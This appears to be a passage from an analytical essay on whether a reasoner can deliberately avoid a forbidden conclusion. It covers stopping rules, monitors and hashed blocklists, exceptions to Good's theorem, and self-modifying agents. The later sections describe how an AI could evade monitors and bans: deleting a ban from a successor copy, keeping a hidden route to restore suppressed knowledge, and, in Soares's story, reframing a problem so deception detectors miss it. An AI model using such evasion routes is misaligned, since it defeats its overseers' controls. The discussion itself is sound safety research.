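Mele's account does not require a reasoner to know the conclusion it avoids, but in ordinary cases it does not require a policy of avoidance either, because nobody in Kunda's experiment had to decide on anything. Bias of this kind is also unreliable. Mele describes Don, who deceives himself into thinking that a journal wrongly rejected his article. Before submitting it, Don may have wanted just as much to believe that it was ready, yet he kept checking it for another week. Mele suggests that Don cared more about avoiding a mistake then. A reasoner that relied on wishful bias might likewise compare Ann with Cal as soon as a mistake about their ages would have serious consequences.

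Mele also discusses people who deceive themselves on purpose. Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, expecting to forget that this is false. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. His plan works because he doesn't have to know the truth and believe the lie at the same time, but he did know the truth when he made the plan.

Beth's case is closer to what restraint requires. She is twelve, her father has died, and she chooses to look at happy photographs and to turn away from memories of him leaving her behind while he played with her brothers. She may come to believe, falsely, that he loved her most. She directs her attention intentionally, but she does not intend to deceive herself and has not first worked out how her father really felt.

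Mele's account is therefore more compatible with a deliberate policy than Davidson's is. Restraint should also be easier than self-deception in one respect, because the reasoner only has to lack a belief, not hold a false one. It would be hard to carry out a plan to believe that Cal is older while remembering why one had made it. But a reasoner can knowingly follow a plan not to compare Ann with Cal, as long as the plan doesn't specify who is older.

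### Four ways to stop

To avoid a forbidden conclusion, a reasoner needs a rule for when to stop thinking. It could stop when it encounters a particular topic, a particular pair of premises or the forbidden statement itself, or a separate monitor could decide when it should stop.

| When the reasoner stops | What somebody has to know | What the rule misses | What it blocks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
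| Ann's and Cal's ages both come up | The names and the subject | Working out who left school first | When Ben could have been born |
| Two listed premises come together | Every pair that implies the conclusion | Pairs that nobody listed | The average of Ann's and Cal's birth years |
| It forms the sentence "Ann is older than Cal" | The forbidden conclusion | "Cal is younger than Ann" | Repeating somebody else's guess |
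| A separate monitor objects | The monitor needs the list, but the reasoner doesn't | Steps the monitor doesn't understand | Harmless steps that look suspicious |

It is hard to choose how wide the topic should be in a rule about topics. If the topic is Cal's age, the reasoner can't even say how old Cal was in 1970. If the topic is only who is older, the rule doesn't stop the question about Ben.

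The reasoner can get around a rule about pairs of premises, which looks more precise, by replacing the listed premises with others. From Ann's birth year it can work out that she turned 18 in 1968, and from Cal's that he turned 18 in 1978. Neither result is on the list, but together they show who is older. The reasoner could prevent this by recording where each result came from and treating it like its source. However, the lower limit on Ben's birth year comes from Ann's and the upper limit comes from Cal's, so the rule would then also forbid combining those limits into a range for Ben, unless somebody wrote an exception.

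Checking for the forbidden statement itself blocks the least, but by the time the reasoner has a sentence to check, it has usually derived that sentence from premises it accepts. A program could put each new sentence in a temporary store and delete the forbidden one before it affected anything else. This would keep the conclusion out of its beliefs, but the program would still have derived it. People have no obvious equivalent of such a store.

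A separate monitor avoids giving the reasoner a list. But to catch the question about leaving school, the monitor has to recognise that it is indirectly a question about age, so it may need to be nearly as capable as the reasoner, and may work out the forbidden conclusion itself. Its interruptions could also reveal the answer, as a database's refusals can, unless it stops the comparison regardless of what the result would be. The best of these arrangements is probably a monitor that holds only forbidden questions and checks each question before the reasoner starts on it.

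### A list that nobody can read

A reasoner might also carry its own list of forbidden sentences in a form it can't read, so that it recognises one only after forming it. A one-way hash function turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. The reasoner could store the hash of "Ann is older than Cal", hash every sentence it forms, and stop if a new hash matches the stored one.

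An ordinary hash gives little protection when there are few possible texts. With three people, there are only six sentences of the form "X is older than Y", so a reasoner could hash all six and see which one is on the list.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a real system that faces this problem. SecureDNA checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazardous sequences, and its designers wanted to keep both the list and the customers' orders private. It uses a hash that also depends on a secret key, which is split among several servers. The servers help to hash each order without access to its contents, and they limit how much anyone can hash, so trying every possibility is impractical. By design, nobody has a readable copy of the whole list.

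When Baum and colleagues ran the system on real orders totalling 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA), more than 99% of the sequences passed, and they found no alarms caused by chance matches. This is good evidence that such a list can avoid needless blocking, but it does not measure what the system would miss.

Paraphrase is the obvious weakness for a reasoner. "Cal is younger than Ann" and "Ann is older than Cal" have completely different hashes, so an exact match for one won't catch the other. SecureDNA adds precomputed variants to its list. The reasoner could instead rewrite every comparison using "older than" before hashing it. This works for simple sentences about age, but nobody can list every way of expressing a thought in ordinary language.

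The list can also reveal answers. If it contains only true conclusions and the reasoner may test any number of sentences, a match for "Ann is older than Cal" reveals that Ann is older, without any of the four facts. Limiting the number of tests slows this down, but with only six possible sentences, the limit would have to be very strict. Listing "Cal is older than Ann" as well is a better protection, because a match then reveals only which question is forbidden.

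Hashing hides the list, but the reasoner still has to form a thought before checking it. As with the monitor, it is safer to write out questions and check them before starting work. The reasoner could then write the list itself, since it can hash the question without knowing who is older.

### Why no test can be perfect

A permitted question can still lead to a forbidden conclusion, so the ideal monitor would predict where a line of thought will end. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can make such predictions for every possible program. His theorem covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack.

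No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will reach the forbidden conclusion that Ann is older than Cal. For any program and its input, we can write a second program that runs the first one, discards its output, and then prints "Ann is older than Cal". The second program reaches the forbidden conclusion if and only if the first one finishes. A perfect test for the forbidden conclusion would therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

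If a program reaches a forbidden conclusion, running it for long enough will confirm that it does, but there is no general way to confirm that a program never will. This is a problem for a reasoner that wants to avoid the conclusion, because it gets the confirmation only by reaching the conclusion.

Rice's theorem only rules out a single test that is right about every program. A monitor can still be right every time about a reasoner that only compares the ages of three people. The theorem also allows tests that make mistakes in only one direction. Some programming languages, for example, reject any program that might try to add a number to a word, including some that never would. A test that stops every line of thought misses no forbidden ones, so the practical value of a cautious test depends on how much it has to block.

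A monitor can need very little computation to recognise a forbidden line of thought. Yudkowsky's mathematician must never learn whether 333 is prime, so a monitor has to stop the mathematician from multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). It can do this without working out the answer, by checking only the last digits. The product of two whole numbers ends in 3 only if their last digits are 1 and 3, or 7 and 9, so a monitor that stopped all such multiplications would never let one produce 333. It would also stop harmless ones, such as 7 × 49 = 343, but if last digits were random it would stop only 4% of multiplications in total. The mathematician would need further checks for other methods, such as adding up the digits.

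An equally cautious test for Ann and Cal could stop any line of thought that draws, even indirectly, on facts about both of them. It would catch comparisons made through Ben, through their birth years or through the years they turned 18. It would also stop the reasoner from working out the full range for Ben's birth, which is a much greater loss than one multiplication in 25.

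## When a rational agent prefers not to know

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the *expected utility* of a decision, which is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Under those assumptions, an agent has no reason to refuse relevant information that is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to two earlier sources, an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and an article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

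A rational agent can therefore prefer not to know something only when one of Good's assumptions fails. This happens in several realistic situations, and some of them could give a reasoner a sensible motive for leaving a conclusion underived.

### Why free information normally helps

Suppose someone offers a prize worth 10 for naming the older of two strangers, Ann and Cal, and nothing for a wrong answer. An agent that knows nothing about them has an even chance of winning, so the choice is worth 5. If it can first open an envelope that contains the answer, it will always win, and the choice is worth 10.

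The envelope would help even if it held only a clue, such as whether Ann is older than Ben. If all six age orders of Ann, Ben and Cal are equally likely, either answer lets the agent name the right person two times out of three, so the choice is worth about 6.7.

The proof is short. For each possible result e of looking and each available act a, let g(e, a) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a once the agent has learned e. An agent that decides blind has to choose one act for every result, so the best it can get is

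max over a of [ Σ over e of g(e, a) ].

An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, so it gets

Σ over e of [ max over a of g(e, a) ].

The second figure can't be smaller than the first, because the informed agent can always do what it would have done without the information. It is larger if at least one possible result would make a different act better.

Now suppose that opening the envelope also brings a later cost of 8. Looking is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, while guessing is still worth 5, so the agent should leave the envelope closed. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only free information. Wheeler describes, and disagrees with, the usual view that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of this kind, which the agent only has to weigh against the benefit. That view doesn't explain where a cost of 8 would come from.

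Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists assumptions that the proof leaves unstated. One is that looking doesn't change what the agent looks at. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Another is that the agent is certain it will adjust its credences correctly and then choose the best act.

Skyrms also shows that the proof still works if the agent gets no information from outside and its beliefs change only because it thinks about something. The agent must trust the change in advance. For example, its credence in a statement, supposing that its later credence will be 80%, must already be 80%. A reasoner that is now 50% sure that Ann is older than Cal must then expect its credence after thinking to average 50%.

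To apply this to a reasoner that holds all four facts but has not combined them, we have to treat the conclusion as uncertain even though the facts settle it, as theories of logical uncertainty do. Declining an easy inference then needs the same sort of justification as refusing to open a free envelope, and preferring not to work it out isn't enough by itself.

### A later self with other preferences

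An agent's preferences may shift somewhat between learning something and acting on it. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) studied someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm them in the future. They can find out how harmful it is for free, but they can't commit to a plan, and at each moment they give the present more weight than they earlier thought it should have.

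An example shows how ignorance can help. Suppose a treat tomorrow would give a person pleasure worth 4 and later cause them harm of either 5 or 15, with equal probability. Today they weigh the pleasure and the harm equally, so they want to abstain in both cases. Tomorrow they will give the harm only half as much weight.

If they stay ignorant, they will expect harm of 10, count it as 5, and abstain. If they learn that the harm is 15, they will count it as 7.5 and also abstain. But if they learn that it is 5, they will count it as 2.5 and eat the treat, for a net loss of 1 by today's standards. Finding out therefore has an expected value of −0.5, compared with 0 for staying ignorant.

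In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a person may stop learning for this reason after reaching certain beliefs about the harm. They report that every outcome with strategic ignorance is better for the person at every stage than full learning, so the ignorance doesn't just benefit an earlier self at a later one's expense.

The later self can also be unreliable even if it wants the same things. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops Good's assumption that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and argues that rationality can then require it to reject free and relevant information. In the example of the prize, an agent that expected to misread the answer 60% of the time would expect to win only 40% of the time after opening the envelope, and would do better to guess. Such frequent error is much more plausible when the agent has to judge the bearing of a complicated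 result than when it reads a one-word answer, and this gives a fallible reasoner a modest reason for caution.

Both exceptions arise only when the agent cannot control how it will later respond. Someone who could decide today not to eat the treat tomorrow would have no reason to avoid learning about it.

### Other agents who react to what one knows

A negotiator who doesn't know her employer's highest acceptable price can't reveal it. More generally, if others can see or predict what an agent knows, they may treat the agent differently, and Good's proof doesn't account for this.

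Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, described an extreme version in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether somebody created their options by behaving badly. Such agents may want to commit as soon as possible, before others do.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 10 units to share, and each can demand 7 or 3. If both demand 7, neither gets anything. A is very good at predicting B, and B knows this, so B commits to demanding 7. A predicts the commitment, and its best response is to demand 3. If A had been unable to predict B, and B had known that, the commitment could not have influenced A's choice. B would then have had less reason to make it, and A might have got 7 units instead of 3.

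A might respond by committing to 7 before thinking about B at all. But B can reason the same way, and then both get nothing. Kokotajlo worries that agents will commit too early, with disastrous results. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a related danger, that AI systems able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands, although the same ability could help them cooperate.

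The problem matters here because A's mistake, if it is one, was to infer what B would do from what it already knew about B. That makes the case a closer match to restraint than an unopened envelope is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, proposed as a solution that an agent should not simulate the other until it has committed itself, which amounts to restraint.

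The post's author soon worried that the plan relies on both parties being able to think clearly about what to commit to. A few days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the weaker claim that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. The first worry seems serious, because a sensible commitment depends on what the other agent is likely to accept, and that is hard to judge without thinking about what it will do.

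A can lose its advantage even if it is uncertain what B will do. Suppose A thinks B will demand 7 with probability p, and 3 otherwise. Demanding 3 gives A 3 units for sure, and demanding 7 gives it 7(1 − p) on average, so A gives way once p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Refusing to complete the prediction therefore protects A very little if it already suspects that B will demand 7.

### Different rules for choosing

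The remaining exceptions depend on replacing Good's theory of how a rational agent chooses. They are more controversial than the exceptions involving later selves and rivals, because a critic can reject the replacement theory instead of accepting that ignorance is rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a kind of risk aversion that expected utility theory doesn't allow. On her view, an agent may weight a chance p of getting something better by a number other than p. Suppose the weight is p², and the agent must choose between a certain utility of 4 and a bet with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0. It values the bet at 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, so it takes the certain 4.

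The agent can now get a free clue, which is equally likely to raise the probability of winning to 70% or lower it to 50%. At 70% the agent would value the bet at 4.9 and take it. At 50% it would value the bet at 2.5 and keep the certain 4. Before looking, it therefore faces a 35% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 4 and a 15% chance of nothing if it chooses to look. That is an 85% chance of at least 4 and a 35% chance of 6 more, so the agent values the whole plan at 0.85² × 4 + 0.35² × 6, or about 3.6. This is less than the certain 4, so it declines the clue.

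The 15% is the chance that an encouraging clue will lead the agent into a losing bet. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for more evidence is not always rational, because the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the possible gain. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk aversion is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for the purpose of forming accurate beliefs.

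Anyone who finds this hard to accept can take it as a reason to doubt the theory. As in the treat example, an agent that could commit to the certain 4 regardless of the clue would lose nothing by looking.

Skyrms gives an exception for *evidential decision theory*, on which agents should choose the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If its predictions are right 60% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth $600,000 by this theory, and taking both is worth $401,000.

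Now suppose the predictor lets you look inside the opaque box first, and is just as accurate about people who accept. Once you know what is in the box, taking both always gives you $1,000 more. Accepting the offer is therefore a sign that you will take both, and that the million probably isn't there. An evidential decision theorist should refuse to look. Someone who chooses by an act's effects can reply that looking doesn't change what is in the box.

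Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) when an agent would pay not to have information. One case they examined is an agent with no single credence. Suppose a stranger has secretly written down "heads" or "tails", and the agent tosses a fair coin. It can have a certain 4, or a bet that pays 10 if the coin matches the word. Before the agent sees the coin, the probability of a match is one half, whatever the stranger's habits, so the bet is worth 5. After it sees the coin, the outcome depends only on the stranger's word, and the agent has no idea how likely either word is. If it judges such bets by the worst case, it now values this one at 0 and takes the 4, so it would have paid up to 1 beforehand not to see the coin.

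Another of their conditions concerns probabilities that don't add up in the usual way over infinitely many possibilities. If every whole number were equally likely, an agent that learned the first of two randomly chosen numbers would become certain that the second was larger, whatever the first was. It could foresee this, so its present credence that the second is larger would not match the average of its later ones. This problem doesn't arise with the birth years of two people.

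### People who choose not to know

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel have collected many examples of what they call *deliberate ignorance*. Kornhauser quotes their definition, "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information", and notes that they are especially interested in cases where the information would be easy to get. Hertwig and Engel describe several purposes, including avoiding regret, preserving a surprise, performing better, gaining an advantage in bargaining, and judging impartially, as when an orchestra has musicians audition behind a screen.

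Some of these purposes fit the exceptions to Good's theorem. The *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* separates not wanting to know something from not wanting to use it. People may not want to know something because the knowledge would spoil another experience, or may not want to use it because they don't trust their self-control. The chapter also describes a strategic kind, where getting information would send a signal to others.

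Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease, is the standard medical case. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can tell them whether they did years before any symptoms, but most people at risk don't take it. The result could help them decide whether to have children or how much to save. But no treatment stops the disease, and they can't unlearn a bad result. For someone who expects to live with that knowledge for twenty years, a benefit of 5 followed by a harm of 8 may be a fair description of the test.

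*Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of participants offered a restaurant-style meal chose to ignore free information about its calories. It also found that ignoring the information led people at risk to eat significantly more calories. The researchers argue that people avoid the information so they can overindulge without guilt. Some of the 58% may simply not have cared about calories, so the figure is an upper limit on how many were avoiding guilt.

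In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, ignorance keeps a person from overindulging, but in this experiment it seems to have helped people overindulge. A person's refusal to learn something is therefore poor evidence that ignorance serves their long-term interests.

### Mistakes that serve a purpose

In all these cases, people avoid a fact that they don't have. The experiments in *Motivated Errors*, by the economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2022), come closer to declined inference, because the participants had all the information they needed in front of them. Exley and Kessler ran three sets of experiments with 5,432 people to find out whether people make more mistakes when a mistake gives them an excuse to be selfish.

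One set of experiments used very easy arithmetic. People chose between money for themselves and a bundle that benefited a charity. Adding "+0" to the bundle, which obviously didn't change its value, made people about 6 percentage points less likely to choose it. When both options benefited charities, so that nobody could gain by being confused, the "+0" made almost no difference.

Adding "+1" instead, which did make the bundle more valuable, raised the share of people choosing it by about 11 points when their own money was at stake and about 28 points when it wasn't. That difference is harder to interpret, since a slightly larger donation may matter less to someone who would have to give up their own money for it. This can't explain the result for adding zero, which left the donation unchanged.

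The comparison resembles the test that separates restraint from incapacity, which keeps the effort of an inference the same and changes only the conclusion. People who handled the zero correctly when it didn't affect their own money could obviously add zero, but they went wrong when the right answer was inconvenient.

Exley and Kessler found mixed results in more complicated tasks, which tested *correlation neglect*, in which people treat overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Selfish motives made these errors worse in some cases and reduced them in others, apparently because people reasoned better when doing so gave them an excuse to be selfish.

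The evidence that motives affect such choices is fairly strong. Exley and Kessler published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2024. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced every reported result from the original data and code, but they couldn't fully check whether the results hold under other methods of analysis because data on individual participants were missing.

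The experiments can't show whether participants ignored the conclusion or never drew it, because both lead to the same choice. Exley and Kessler say that the results are consistent with people "acting confused". Someone who acts confused may have seen that the zero added nothing, then used the clutter as an excuse. But someone who stopped reading at the sight of a longer sum would not have drawn the conclusion at all. A follow-up could pay people afterwards to state each bundle's total, and time their answers. If those who had chosen selfishly were slower on the bundles with a zero, they had perhaps not worked out the total before.

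A 6-point effect also leaves most people's choices unchanged. Even when people have an excuse, this kind of avoidance is too unreliable for a reasoner that must never reach a forbidden conclusion.

### The envelope and the premises

Good's theorem treats learning a fact and drawing a conclusion alike, but a conclusion is harder to avoid. A person who doesn't want the result of a genetic test can decline it once, and the result stays in the laboratory or is never produced. A reasoner that knows the four facts about Ann, Ben and Cal already has everything it needs to derive the answer, and every question about Ben makes it consider those facts again.

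Even a small chance of failure adds up under those conditions. If the reasoner had a 1% chance of drawing the conclusion each time a related question came up, and the occasions were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of drawing it at least once in a hundred questions. The person with the envelope faces this repeated risk only if someone keeps handing the envelope back.

People sometimes move from one position to the other. Someone who has declined the test for Huntington's disease may later notice small involuntary movements in their hands and remember that a parent's illness began that way. They can now learn the answer without the test, so they can avoid knowing only by not putting the two facts together, which is harder than declining a test.

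Other people can also inspect an envelope's seal, which matters whenever the benefit of ignorance depends on what others believe. In the bargaining example, A gains from not predicting B only if B thinks A hasn't done so. A could show that it had never received B's plans. But if A already had everything it needed to predict B, it would have much more trouble showing that it hadn't made the prediction, because an inference need not leave a trace that B could check.

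## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its own blind spot

A *blind spot* is an area of inquiry that a reasoner has arranged not to enter, such as the comparison of Ann's age with Cal's. People change their habits of thought slowly, but a program that can edit its own code might remove such a ban in a single step. A blind spot is *reflectively stable* if the reasoner chooses to keep it when able to rewrite itself. A blind spot that lasts only because the reasoner can't reach the relevant code, or hasn't noticed the gap, is not reflectively stable.

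### The argument for removal

A simple argument suggests that a capable agent would not keep a blind spot:

1. The agent has goals that have nothing to do with the blind spot.
2. The missing conclusion would help it achieve some of them.
3. Keeping the blind spot is not itself one of its goals.
4. So the agent will remove the blind spot if it can.

The agent can see that a conclusion would be useful without knowing what it is. If it has to give an heirloom to the older of Ann and Cal, it can tell that knowing who is older would help. The second premise fails when the agent is better off not knowing, as in some kinds of bargaining, but the answer to a question that comes up in many ordinary tasks is usually worth knowing.

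The argument also assumes that the agent knows about its blind spot. Omohundro gave a reason to expect this in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts this tendency. An agent that studied its own thinking would probably notice a question it never finishes answering.

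Omohundro also argued that almost all such systems will have a drive to protect their *utility functions*, the rules by which they score possible outcomes, because a system whose goals changed would do less to achieve its present ones. If the agent's utility function gives weight to not knowing who is older, this drive also protects the blind spot. His argument therefore supports removing the blind spot only if the third premise is true. The argument is also informal and concerns systems that behave roughly like rational economic agents, and a designer might build another kind.

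He also allowed for exceptions, suggesting in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that a criminal system might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid imprisonment. An agent might likewise accept a blind spot so that it is allowed to operate. But if it values the blind spot only for that reason, it has a motive to leave itself a hidden way to restore the knowledge later.

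### A theorem about agents that rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument about protecting goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and, depending on the version of the model, either its next *policy* (a complete rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. They compared three kinds of agent.

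| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Whose future choices it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Its present policy's | It gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy's | It is indifferent to rewriting itself, and may do itself damage |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future policy's | It makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

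Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum forever. The hedonistic program uses the bug and stops trying to win at chess. The realistic program predicts that using the bug would make it play badly later, which is a loss by its current goals, so it leaves those goals unchanged.

According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent actually adopts will choose equally good actions, judged by the original utility function. This is a strong result about goals, but it gives much less support to the idea that an agent would keep a blind spot. If a blind spot lowers the agent's expected utility by that same measure, the first policy wasn't optimal and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does cover agents with harmless blind spots, but it is consistent with their either keeping or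 dropping them.

The proof also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on how it has modified itself. An agent that values its own ignorance seems to violate this assumption, because it cares about its internal state. Everitt and colleagues considered penalizing self-modification but preferred not to, because some changes are useful, such as faster code, and it may be hard to write a penalty that spares only those. A penalty for reopening one question would be narrower, but somebody would still have to define what counts as reopening it.

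A further assumption is that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A real program might lose its blind spot by accident while tidying its code. An agent could reduce this risk by requiring proof before any change, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" design, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. But if the agent did not value the blind spot, this rule would only delay its removal until the agent proved that removing it was worthwhile.

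Two problems that Everitt and colleagues list for realistic agents are more directly relevant than the theorem. Designers may want an agent to explore, by sometimes trying actions that look worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. Exploring usually lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop. For the same reason, an agent may remove a blind spot that its designers installed for purposes the agent doesn't share.

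Self-modification can create a blind spot as well as remove one. Some agents are designed to learn better goals over time, but depending on how this is done, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because its later goals would not serve its present ones.

### What exactly the agent values

If an agent values not knowing who is older, the third premise is false and the argument for removing the blind spot fails. Whether the blind spot lasts depends on how much the agent values it, and in what form.

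Suppose knowing who is older would be worth 1 a day to the agent's other goals. If the agent counts finding out as a single loss of 50, it will look as soon as it expects to use the answer for more than 50 days. If it instead counts each day of knowing as a loss of 2, the blind spot is worth keeping however long the agent runs. Now suppose somebody accidentally reveals that Ann is older. An agent that dislikes only the act of finding out will use the answer, since it faces no further loss, whereas one that dislikes each day of knowing has a reason to forget it.

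The agent might value not thinking that Ann is older, not believing it, or having nobody derive it. If it can delegate, it could satisfy the first two values but violate the third by having someone or something else derive the conclusion and act on it. It could write a short program that reads the four facts, works out who is older, sends that person the heirloom and reports nothing back. It could ask a human helper to do the same. Or it could build a successor that has the four facts and no ban, and let it handle the family's affairs.

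Building a successor is the most troubling case, because it hardly differs from rewriting oneself. An agent can copy its code to another machine, delete the ban from the copy and switch itself off. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises this in a footnote to *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), a forum post about an AI trained never to think deceptive thoughts. The AI might decide that a task is beyond it and write another AI to do it. Failing to copy its deception detector into the new AI is not deceptive, so it does not trigger the detector. Soares calls this one reason to study how to make an AI want to pass on its limitations.

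The agent could instead want nobody to derive the conclusion, which would close these loopholes but go much too far. It would then have a motive to stop Ann's relatives from comparing birthdays, and perhaps to destroy Cal's school records. A better goal is that no system the agent builds, runs or asks should derive the conclusion. This gives the agent no motive to interfere with the relatives, but it now has to supervise its helpers as well as itself. Omohundro pointed out in 2013 that a system will be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's, so an agent with this goal has some reason to delegate less.

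### Leaving minds out of the model

The best-known proposals for a lasting blind spot cover far more than two people's ages. *Behaviorist genie*, from Arbital, an online guide to AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes an AI that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Such an AI could be extremely good with material objects and technology, but it would not understand its programmers in enough detail to manipulate them.

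Yudkowsky sketched two designs for such an AI. The first may modify itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and sends it to the approved models. This exclusion must be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would keep it when modifying itself. Yudkowsky listed this requirement but offered no method for meeting it. The second AI doesn't improve itself, and its designers know its algorithm and have limited its abilities from the start. This avoids the question of stability, provided the AI doesn't build a model of people outside itself.

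He thought distant alien civilisations might be easier to exclude than people, because no aliens are visible and leaving them out should barely affect the rest of the AI's picture of the world. By the same reasoning, people are very hard to exclude, since they have affected almost everything an AI on Earth will deal with.

A commenter on the page objected that nobody would give up so much ability for safety unless the world were very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. The commenter also argued that if an AI is under control only as long as it doesn't start thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. I think the second objection is stronger because a system that would turn on people once it understood them also has a strong reason to remove the blind spot. It is weaker if the blind spot is an extra precaution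 in a system that designers have other reasons to trust. Yudkowsky did say that most of the other safety problems would still need solving.

Kumar and Garrabrant made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. If it has learned what people approve of, its design may be good, or may only look good to the people checking it. If it knows nothing about people, a design that looks good is better evidence of a good design, because the check is more independent of the design. They also worried that just a few bugs could turn an AI with a good model of people into one that manipulates them.

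They describe the difficulties themselves. A transit system is for people, so describing the task already conveys something about them, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them. It is also unclear how to tell such an AI what to do, since the usual way to specify a complicated task is to let the AI learn what people want. People also can't closely supervise how the AI reasons without teaching it about themselves, because feedback on reasoning reflects the person who gives it.

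One of their suggestions is to train an AI in a computer-generated world instead of on human text. Like filtering the training data, this withholds premises, so the AI doesn't have to decline any inference. But it isn't clear that the AI would stay ignorant. A very capable AI that had goals and wanted more resources would have reason to study the outside world, which contains people, and might quickly learn what its training left out.

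### When a ban has near neighbours

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that a list of bans tends to fail because an AI switches to the most similar plan that the bans don't cover. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy and then discover that it plans to give them heroin. They penalize this, and the AI turns to cocaine. After further penalties, it tries to invent a new drug, to pay people to administer heroin, and to run advertisements for it.

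Yudkowsky expected this under three conditions: the AI searches for anything that meets some criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every option close to a banned one, and the designers have not managed to specify everything they care about. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a ban on the centre square is safe because there are only nine squares to check. The ages of three people are closer to this simple case, while human minds are an extremely rich domain.

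A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Paul agreed with the reasoning but thought the problem counted only against designs that maximise something and patch the bad results with penalties. He considered such designs plainly unworkable and expected sensible people to build something else. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will choose by consequences or maximise anything over a rich space. He thought they would, including the "approval" agents Paul preferred.

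His own remedy was to let an AI work only within approved categories of plans. The equivalent for a blind spot is to list the questions a reasoner may ask. This is safer than listing the ones it may not ask, but it makes the reasoner much less useful on questions that nobody foresaw.

An agent that values its blind spot is better placed to keep it than one that merely obeys a ban, but only if it values the right thing. An agent that only wants to avoid the sentence "Ann is older than Cal" will still be willing to find out who left school first, which is a close substitute. It has to want to avoid knowing their order by any route, because then its search for ways to meet its goals will include ways to avoid close substitutes. The difficulty that Yudkowsky described is then to define "their order by any route".

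### Reassembling what training removed

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares takes the problem inside the mind. His AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its training has left it with mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deceiving them. Soares tells the story roughly as follows:

1. The staff review long instructions before starting work, so long instructions cause delays. The AI can't think about the review, because that would be a step towards evading it. It sees only that delays grow with length, and estimates a more than 1% chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
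2. It looks for the cause, but its thoughts keep stopping when they turn to the staff. A monitoring process treats this as an ordinary fault.
3. The monitoring process has the problem translated into an abstract graph, a format that the AI also uses for strategy games. The staff are now nodes, and the deception detectors don't recognise them.
4. The AI finds a solution in the graph, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first.
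5. It translates the solution back, discovers that it had lacked no knowledge, and starts to investigate why its thoughts had stopped.

No step is deceptive by itself. Training could remove the AI's habit of restating problems in another form, but only by crippling the AI. Soares argues, more fundamentally, that deceiving the staff would serve the AI's immediate goals, and that a good general reasoner finds and uses such facts. The reasoner could rederive an age comparison even more easily, by placing the two birth years on a line and checking which is further left.

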